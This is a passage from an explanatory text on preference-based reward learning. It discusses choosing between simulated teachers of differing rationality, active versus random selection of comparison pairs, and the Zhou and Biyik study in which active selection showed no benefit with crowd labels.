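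Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with values of $\beta$ from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. For each pair, a program picked the teacher whose answer it expected to improve the estimated reward the most. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most rational teacher or picking one at random. The program started with the more rational teachers to learn which option was better, then moved to less rational ones to learn how much better it was.

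The result doesn't justify hiring careless workers. It depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap between the two options widens, but careless workers press the wrong key equally often whatever the gap. It also requires knowing each teacher's rationality in advance. Letting human raters answer "slightly better" or "much better" is a simpler way to learn the size of a gap.

### Choosing what to ask

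Active selection means choosing the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model the most. A common approach is to keep several plausible reward models and look for pairs on which they confidently disagree. If one model gives A a 95% chance of winning and another gives it 5%, the label provides about 0.71 bits of information, because it will count strongly against one of them. If both models give A a 50% chance, the label is just as hard to predict but doesn't help choose between them.

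*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of representing this uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method could choose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000. The labels came from a single simulated annotator, and 5% to 15% of them were wrong. Active selection fitted the preferences significantly faster than random selection for three of the five methods. For the paper's own method, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

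The researchers then repeated the test with real crowd labels from Yuan and colleagues' project. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection. Zhou and Biyik suggest that members of the crowd had different preferences, which the reward models could not represent. But none of the methods fitted the crowd's labels well, however the pairs were chosen, so 60 noisy labels may have been too few for selection to matter.

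Active selection may also favour pairs that are hard for people to judge, which would produce more wrong labels than random selection. Christiano and colleagues reported mixed results in 2017 from choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, which made some policies worse. Random selection is therefore a sensible default for a crowd. It is also easier to organise, because all the pairs from one stage of training can be sent out at once, without waiting for the reward model to learn from each answer.
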